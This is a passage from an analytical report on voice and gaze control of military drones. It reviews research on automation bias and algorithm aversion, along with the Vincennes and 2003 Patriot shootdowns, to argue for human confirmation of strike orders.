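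Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, tested voice control in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter. Participants supervised two helicopters and three drones, sorted aerial photographs, watched for instrument warnings and answered radio calls. With voice control alone, they did worse on every task than with a touchscreen or a mixture of the two, and reported a higher workload and poorer situational awareness. The result doesn't rule out voice for infantry, because a squad leader on foot has no touchscreen within easy reach, but it is a good reason to provide a second way of giving orders when the radio is busy.

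Sound isn't always better for messages from the machine either. In another experiment by Kancler and colleagues, ten people switched attention between a large and a small display. Any prompt sped up their responses, but a sound worked no better than a visual signal. The researchers, following Wickens, suggest that sound offers little advantage when the visual signal is close to what the person is watching. An outline around the barn might therefore serve as a read-back and leave the leader free to listen to the radio.

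### Soldiers talking to robots

Speech has done well in trials where the operator chooses from a list. In an Army experiment reported by Brown and colleagues, sergeants and officer candidates controlling a ground robot finished menu tasks faster by speech than by hand, and with less mental load. In a separate Marine Corps assessment of route clearance and searches, most of the bomb-disposal technicians and engineers found the missions easier with speech added to the hand controls. Both trials tested one company's product, and the Marine result rests on the users' opinions, but the participants were the kind of people who would use such controls. *Commercial Speech Recognition Technology in the Military Domain* also reports a benefit from speech in a simulated drone control station.

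Steering a machine by voice is harder. When 21 enlisted soldiers drove a robot around a course, they were slower with speech than with a wrist-worn mouse, largely because they had to repeat commands, though they liked having their hands free. Better speech recognition should remove much of the repetition, but steering with commands like "left a bit, stop, back" would still be clumsy. Voice control suits a drone that can fly itself to a destination far better than one that needs constant correction.

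A leader who gives drones orders by voice still has to supervise them and remember what each one is doing. *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles* describes two experiments with speech and gamepad control in which novices reported more workload as the number of vehicles grew, particularly between one and three.

These trials used older recognition software than a company would supply today. Primordial, one such company, told Breaking Defense that it had field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. But the outlet judged in January 2026 that AI still handled voice worse than text, and it expected voice control to be the hardest part of the Pentagon's new contest.

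### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

That contest opened on 13 January 2026 and gave companies 12 days to apply. They were to supply only software, which had to run existing air, ground and sea vehicles with little modification. According to NextGen Defense, the software also had to stay within limits set by the operator and keep working without satellite navigation or the cloud. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group helps run the contest, said in the Defense Innovation Unit announcement that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

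The contest covers much more than translation. Manson reports that it has five phases, beginning with software and moving on to live vehicles. Later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing", and the last is "launch to termination". SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were expected to work on the whole project.

OpenAI's reported role is narrower. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), it partnered with two of the selected companies, and its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not run the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. Some of the people who spoke to Manson wanted the same limit on all generative AI in the contest.

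Withholding targeting authority from the model is sensible, but the model could still put the wrong building into a strike order. This is because a voice system turns "that building" into a position on a map when it translates the spoken order. The limit would be more effective if the model had to leave unclear elements blank, so that only the leader could fill them in.

Google left the contest on 11 February, after its proposal had succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest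 During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal.

The contest was originally scheduled to last about six months, but it was still running when the Pentagon reported progress on 19 November. The results will come out when it ends, according to Newsroom America. So an official choosing a voice system now can't use the contest to compare how often the entrants' software gets an order wrong.

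Public accounts can also be vague about who picks the target. In a Pentagon video of a separate experiment on 8 January, one drone led three others in an attack on simulated tanks. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts could be true if the operator chose the group of tanks and the drone chose among them, but an approving official would need to know who chose what.

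### Pointing with the eyes

An eye-tracking headset is another way to identify which barn a leader means by "that barn". The leader looks at the barn and speaks, and the software combines the direction of gaze with the map. This is quick, leaves both hands on the rifle, and removes the need to describe one grey building among several.

The accuracy of selecting by gaze depends on what the leader is looking at. A small sideways error matters little with a barn but could shift the selection from a tractor to a man standing beside it. Errors in distance are a bigger problem on open ground. For someone whose eyes are 1.7 metres above a flat field, a point 200 metres away lies only about half a degree below the horizon. An error of a tenth of a degree up or down would move the estimated point to roughly 250 or 165 metres. Gaze should therefore select only objects that the software can outline,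 never a bare patch of field.

People also look at things for many reasons. A leader about to order an attack on the vehicle may glance at the man with the bucket because he might be a farmer. If the software reads the leader's gaze at that moment, it selects the man instead of the vehicle. The software should keep its outline on one object until the leader accepts or changes the selection.

Markers also attract the eye. If the planner has put a red marker on the tractor, the leader will probably look there, and the gaze will seem to confirm the planner's choice. A log would then record that the leader looked at the target and ordered the strike, even if the leader never worked out what was under the tarpaulin.

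### Which orders to confirm, and how to cancel them

The amount of checking an order gets should depend on the harm it could do if misunderstood. Reading back all 30 orders in an hour would take nearly five minutes of the leader's time. If only three need to be read back, that falls to about half a minute. The leader is also more likely to listen to three read-backs than to thirty, most of which would be correct.

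| Order | Confirmation | How to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, hold or return | None; the drones act at once | Give a new order |
| Search within an area agreed beforehand | None; the headset shows the tasks as the drones start | Say "cancel" or press the stop button |
| Leave that area, or stop watching a flank | A short read-back of what will change, which the leader accepts aloud | The same, and the order lapses if the drones receive it late |
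| Attack, or pass a target to someone who will | A current image, the position and any friendly troops nearby; the leader presses a separate control | The stop button, up to a time given in the read-back |

The separate control for attacks matters because a microphone may pick up a "yes" meant for a rifleman. A spoken password doesn't solve this problem. In an imagined scenario in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, an officer orders an underwater drone to attack and ends the order with a personal authorisation code. The code helps establish who is speaking, but it is equally valid if the software has chosen the wrong target.

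If the leader leaves out the target, the software should prompt for it and never supply one. If the height is missing, the software can use a default the squad set before the patrol, provided the headset labels it as a default. When the leader says "no, the north barn", the software should change only that element and read it back, while the drones continue their previous task.

A drone has to be easier to stop by voice than to start. The software should act on anything that sounds reasonably like "stop", since a false stop usually delays the drone by a few seconds. Every soldier in the squad should be able to give the command, because a rifleman may see a child nearby before the squad leader does. They all also need to know what the drone will do when it stops. Hovering in place is a reasonable default in open air, but a drone in the line of fire should back away.

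An order to cancel an attack can't reach a drone if the link has failed. The designer can require the drone to keep receiving permission until the last moment, in which case jamming will stop the attack, or can let it continue alone. Requiring permission is the better choice at a farm where people may still be feeding animals. The squad should choose the setting before the patrol, because the leader won't be able to change it once the link is gone.

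## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments

When a leader confirms an attack, the log doesn't show whether they studied the image or simply went along with the planner. An experiment can separate the two because the researchers know the right answer and decide when the advice will be wrong. Participants can then accept or reject advice that is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

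| | Person follows the advice | Person doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion) |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (automation bias) | Correct rejection |

Establishing that somebody followed advice is hard, because they might have made the same decision without it. Suppose the planner wrongly labels the tractor an armoured vehicle, and 60 of 100 squad leaders agree to attack it. If 50 of them would have made the same mistake alone, the wrong advice changed ten decisions, but if only five would have, it changed 55.

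*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why measuring over-reliance requires a control group. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who never saw the AI's suggestions still made a matching wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Some cases were probably hard for both the physicians and the AI, so the 57% figure alone could overstate over-reliance.

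The usual solution is to ask for an answer before showing the advice, and then to ask again. If the advice agrees with the first answer, the trial reveals almost nothing about reliance, because someone who trusts the machine and someone who ignores it will both keep their answer. Only disagreements are informative. When there are two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, the two error rates are:

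over-reliance = switches from a right answer to wrong advice ÷ all trials with a right first answer and wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong answers kept despite right advice ÷ all trials with a wrong first answer and right advice

Estimates need a different measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes one called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

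Suppose a leader estimates that a barn is 200 metres away, the planner says 300, and the leader settles on 250. The leader has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. Across many studies, people average about 0.3. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so here too agreement doesn't show whether the leader relied on the advice.

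### What a first answer changes

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may make them more careful. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people over-rely less when they decide alone and see the AI's answer only as a second opinion. A headset, by contrast, puts the red marker on the barn before the leader has formed a view. An experiment that records first answers may therefore underestimate over-reliance at the farm.

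Two medical experiments fit this suspicion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggested category already in view. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave their own answer first, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only about seven percentage points. The tasks were different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the order of events.

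Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing people who see the advice with people who don't. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* did this by having people classify images by their dark and light cells. On images where the simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who saw it made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. This method doesn't disturb people's behaviour and gives a good estimate of the advice's average effect, but it can't identify which people changed their minds.

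### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (published in a journal in 2024), studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and gave a first answer on whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

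In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, regardless of which description participants read.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted about half of all first answers, so people switched in at most about 46% of those cases.

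The estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose and then fell as familiarity with AI increased. It was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the sample of 9,000 suggests, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the familiarity index, where the highest score was 0.86.

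A switch also isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, ignored good advice, or both. Another analysis in the paper comes closer to separating these explanations. It covered people who had done badly in practice, and only their switches that corrected or introduced an error. The share that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as familiarity with AI increased.

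How often people switched after AI advice also depended on their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. People did not consistently prefer the AI to a human adviser. They followed the human more often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in training.

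### Three denominators for one mistake

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had some university education. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

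Cadets who received wrong advice probably followed it about twice as often as the one time in 25 that the percentages suggest. The percentages come from totals of 516 and 1,592 trials. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The totals therefore appear to include every such trial, whether the advice was right or wrong. Cadets could not follow wrong advice when the advice was right, so including those trials roughly halves the percentage.

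| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of those with wrong advice (about half) | 8% | 18% |
| As a share of those with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The paper's own statistical model, which uses only trials with wrong advice, gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These figures are better to quote than 3.9% and 9.0%, but they still include people whose first answer was wrong, so they had no correct answer to abandon. The last row of the table excludes these people by assuming that first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. Accuracy was probably lower under time pressure, so the row is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the cadets' advantage may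 be larger than the published percentages imply.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. Cadets received right advice in about 258 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these, or 89%, as algorithm aversion. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, the advice differed from their first answer in only about 59 of the 258 trials. Most of the 229 must therefore be trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

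Removing them leaves about 30 real refusals in 59 opportunities, or roughly half. The same calculation for civilians gives about 80%. If time pressure cut the cadets' first-answer accuracy to 65%, their figure would be nearer 70%. We therefore can't tell from the published rates, which are both close to 45%, whether the groups differed a lot or a little in how often they rejected correct advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

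Overall switching rates have a similar discrepancy. The paper's text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%, about twice as high. An official who receives a reliance figure from a supplier should ask for its numerator and denominator, and how trials qualified for the denominator.

### What the cadets' result can support

Cadets made fewer errors of commission than the civilians, whichever denominator one uses, but the reason is less clear. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good grounds for doubting themselves. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and still finds fewer errors among cadets, but it can't adjust for every difference between the groups. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people started using language models in between. The civilians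 also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but they say they can't prove that training caused the difference.

They also report that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in training (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. They interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the descriptions of testing are accurate. In this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets' response also shows that a reassuring label can increase reliance on a machine even when its advice is no more accurate.

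The experiment did not test errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so an aid's failure to flag something could not cause them to miss it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites older research in which people monitoring automation noticed fewer errors than people doing the task by hand, even when the automation was unreliable.

The adviser in the cadet experiment only named the aircraft as friendly or enemy and offered no conversation or argument, so the experiment did not test a language model, although Defense One (2026) described the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible concern that fluent, assured language could make automation bias worse, and notes that none of the medical studies it reviewed had tested this directly. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI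 reliance* offers a good way to measure this bias, by counting separately how often students' final answers matched ChatGPT's, how often students switched to ChatGPT's answer, and how often they accepted a wrong one.

### Random advice on whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who could not check their answers. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a series of eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

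The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. Participants didn't know that its advice was random, and they never learned whether any of their decisions had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people met either a life-sized robot or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online, and the reversal rate was 67.3%. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after a disagreement, which is worse than chance. Decisions to fire or withdraw changed about as often as identifications did.

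The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Physical presence had no detectable effect, and people reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box and 67.9% of the time when a humanlike robot talked and gestured. This suggests that a planner that shows only a label on a map could be just as persuasive.

Holbrook and colleagues are right to call this overtrust, given the robot's real accuracy, but it was less foolish given what the participants believed. In the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if that had been true, switching would usually have been the right choice. Those who switched had also been less sure of their first answer (about 50 out of 100) than those who kept it (about 67). Their mistake was to believe that the robot was competent, and the task gave them no way to find out that it wasn't.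 A squad leader is often in the same position, because it may take weeks for anyone to establish what a strike hit, if anyone ever does.

The laboratory participants came from a university, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. They designed it to create uncertainty and a sense of grave stakes. The reversal rates therefore show how people can behave when they have very little information, and shouldn't be used to predict how trained crews with live video would behave.

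### Military personnel who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found the opposite tendency. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. One of the researchers writes in a Carnegie Endowment article (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine.

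This measure differs from the one in the reliance table. Preferring a human source is an error only if the machine is at least as reliable as the officers; otherwise, approving fewer of its strikes is good judgment. The result still weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes, and the participants were the kind of people who would use one.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found no such preference for human advice. They had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human assistant for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse. After answering, they read their assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing the civilians.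 Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human.

The cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. The dilemma has no right answer, so none of these changes counts as over-reliance or under-reliance. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets might have changed their answer simply because they were asked repeatedly. But the machine and the human had much the same influence after months of working together, which is far longer than most experiments allow.

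### Hurried and tired operators

Time pressure could make a leader more or less likely to accept the planner's answer, as the conflicting studies already mentioned suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate with wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

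*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), by the same team, reports that reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two papers probably draw on the same experiment, so they amount to one piece of evidence for a modest effect. The 7% may include reversals that the AI didn't cause, because a pathologist who looks at an image again after two weeks may give a different estimate anyway. It is also a share of all assessments, including those where the expert started out wrong.

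Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure either, because its harder rounds combined shorter time limits with more heavily obscured aircraft. People switched about three and a half percentage points more often in those rounds.

The best evidence on sleep loss comes from *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), which studied 36 active-duty personnel trained to find seabed threats in sonar images. The participants stayed awake for 24 hours and searched in four sessions, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In one daytime session they worked without help. In the others, software circled possible targets, with the same pattern of hits and false alarms as systems in service, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle.

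Smith and colleagues used much better denominators than the West Point study. They divided the number of wrong cues a person accepted by the number of wrong cues that person saw, and the number of right cues the person rejected by the number of right cues they saw.

| Session with cues | Wrong cues accepted | Right cues rejected | Trust in the software (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 27% | 22% | 3.4 |
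| Half past midnight | 21% | 17% | 3.2 |
| 7 a.m. after a night awake | 23% | 19% | 2.9 |

Trust fell with fatigue, but neither kind of error clearly changed, so reliance did not follow trust here. Repeated use may have contributed to the drop in trust, since the night sessions always came last. The researchers think fatigue is the more likely cause because the participants' familiarity with the software did not change.

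Fatigue did affect the operators' judgment of their own work. Their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. A commander who asks a tired squad leader "Are you sure?" may therefore learn less from the answer than usual.

The experiment can't show that the software protected people from the effects of a sleepless night, because nobody searched without it at night. In the daytime, the software did not help people find more targets. Smith and colleagues attribute the steady performance mainly to expertise, since they had found in an earlier study that operators also kept up their performance overnight without cues. Because the circles were on the screen from the start, some of the wrong cues that people accepted were probably on objects they would have marked anyway.

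### From the desk to the farm

The results of these experiments differ less when they are calculated with the same denominator. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer when it contradicted their own. The West Point figures are estimated from the published counts, assuming that the person and the AI disagreed in half the trials.

| Group | Could they check the answer? | Adopted the AI's answer |
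|---|---|---|
| Cadets, easier aircraft rounds | Yes, against a guide | About 19% |
| Civilians, same rounds | Yes, against a guide | About 28% |
| Holbrook's laboratory participants | No, the symbol had gone | 58% |
| Holbrook's online participants | No, the symbol had gone | 67% |

The groups differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. People rely on a machine more when the task is hard and they can't verify the answer. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorting shapes sought more help from automation in difficult trials and were more influenced by it. Greater skill, measured by practice scores or by length of experience in pathology or radiology, was associated with less reliance or smaller losses, although even the most experienced radiologists lost over a third of their accuracy to wrong suggestions.

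Experiments have found both over-reliance and under-reliance, so they don't show that soldiers trust machines too much or too little overall. In Smith's study, operators accepted about a quarter of the wrong cues and rejected about a fifth of the right ones in the same sessions. A designer trying to reduce one error has to measure the other too, since a soldier could avoid following wrong cues by rejecting all cues, including the right ones.

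All of this evidence comes from people who were safe, most of them sitting at a screen, and none of them was carrying a rifle or leading eight soldiers. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that the full effect of automation bias on units under the stress of combat is unknown. He wants the Army to test it at its combat training centres, including with soldiers short of sleep. He also points to a group effect that experiments on individuals can't detect. In NASA flight-deck experiments, crews with automated cues talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists, and followed wrong cues more often. If a squad stops discussing what the planner proposes, it gets little help from a rifleman who can see that the vehicle is a tractor.

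The machines were also unrealistic, because the advice in the aircraft and missile experiments was right only by chance. That gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study, but a planner that unreliable would be worthless. If a planner were wrong once in twenty proposals, a ten-round test would have only a 40% chance of including a mistake, and researchers would need about 400 proposals to observe 20 mistakes. Adding mistakes shortens the test but may also make people more careful, as in Rovira's battlefield experiment, where wrong advice hurt performance more when the aid was usually right. A squad that resists bad advice in a test full of errors might still follow a rare bad proposal from a reliable planner.

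## What past operations show about trust in automated advice

Official inquiries into mistaken attacks describe people who feared for their lives, a condition that experiments can't reproduce. In two well-documented air defence cases, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The software was far older than a modern planner, but its operators, like a planner's users, had to decide quickly whether a symbol on a screen was an enemy.

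### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them and guides missiles towards them. On 3 July 1988 the ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Civil and military aircraft shared the airfield there, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

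| Iranian time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft over the runway at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet | A supervisor reported a military identification signal, and others began calling the aircraft an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
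| 10:22 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain held fire while the crew repeated radio warnings |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Late in this minute, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24:05 | Over 12,000 feet, still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

About 290 people died. The radar had tracked the airliner correctly throughout, and another American ship, the *Sides*, also saw it climbing.

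The false identification began with a control that was easy to misuse. Military and civil aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio queries. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. But the supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left the runway. He had to move his equipment's range setting by hand, so it kept monitoring the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II signal he reported. The ship's main computer never attached that signal to Flight 655.

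The display made the second error, about altitude, harder to catch. The captain and his senior officers shared a picture of the battle on four large screens, but these could not show altitude in real time, so it appeared as a number on smaller read-outs at individual consoles. The captain relied on his officers' spoken reports, and the officer advising him on air threats accepted the report of a descent without checking the read-out in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues.

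Nobody fully explained why the operator reported a descent while his own console showed a climb. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story unconsciously changes new information to fit it. The investigation also considered that he may have called out the falling distance to the aircraft and others may have heard it as altitude. A squad leader could make the same mistake if a headset read out "three hundred, two hundred" without saying what the numbers measured.

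Training and organisation contributed too. The ship had high readiness ratings, but it had left for the Gulf early and missed two exercises meant to prepare crews for the region. The captain had also moved his best air-defence officer to a new position, which included handling radio reports to headquarters, and replaced him with a less experienced officer. The investigation judged the crew adequately trained, but General Crist, who headed US Central Command, concluded that the reassignment had removed a check on information about aircraft.

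The rules added to the danger before anyone looked at the radar. Regional orders initially labeled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a practice Crist said he would have corrected. Commanders also had instructions not to wait for an enemy to strike first. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

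The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an attacker could still have descended from 13,000 feet in the remaining nine miles. Both supported the captain's decision given the information he had. But they were US officers judging US forces, so their approval is weaker evidence than the data tapes, which contradicted the crew.

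### What later accounts get wrong

The first public account was wrong on several points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first said the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor. It was actually climbing and inside the corridor.

Several of the crew remembered seeing an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigation traced one of these memories to a reading 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling through that height. After a mistaken strike at the farm, the squad leader might likewise remember seeing something before the strike that the headset showed only afterwards. A log should therefore record what the display showed at each moment, so that nobody has to rely on memory.

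A more recent error is the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the Navy's investigation, Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Its data showed a steady climb and no Mode II signal, which should have raised doubts, but it never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

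The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes Flight 655's Mode III signal as civilian, but Iranian military aircraft used Mode III too, so the evidence was less clear than that description suggests. The same account says a sailor checked the flight schedule and found no match, partly because of the flight's delay and a change of time zone. A better display could have compared the aircraft with late departures, but the transponder code alone did not prove the aircraft was safe.

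The *Vincennes* is a poor example of automation bias because the crew relied too much on one another's reports and too little on the accurate data from Aegis. Investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. The incident isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion either, since there is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis.

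### How Patriot fired on its own side

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience as a psychologist working with the system.

The first shootdown happened in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A British Tornado was returning to base with an IFF fault that its crew had not detected. As it descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found that description too broad because it covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

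The battery had little help in catching the mistake. FlightGlobal reports that vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so its newly trained crew lacked the usual links to other units. The crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The US and British inquiries gave different weight to the Tornado's transponder fault. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists other contributory factors the board identified, including the rules for firing,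 the crew's training, and the routes assigned to aircraft. The British explanation is more useful to a designer, because transponders will sometimes fail and a battery needs another way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They kept the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the next shootdown went like this:

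1. Radar interference produced a track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. No such missile existed.
2. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries below him were in automatic mode.
3. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired without another command.
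4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile, and found a US Navy F-18 instead. The pilot died.

The software made the first mistake in this case, but the extra safeguard turned a preparatory order into permission to fire. At the farm, "get the mortars ready" could also act as permission to fire if the planner was waiting only for an available mortar crew. Designers should use separate commands for preparing to fire and firing, and show which one the system will carry out.

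An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. The system had shown the crew a ballistic missile, so they had no reason to abort, and Hawley doubts that they ever knew they had fired at an F-18.

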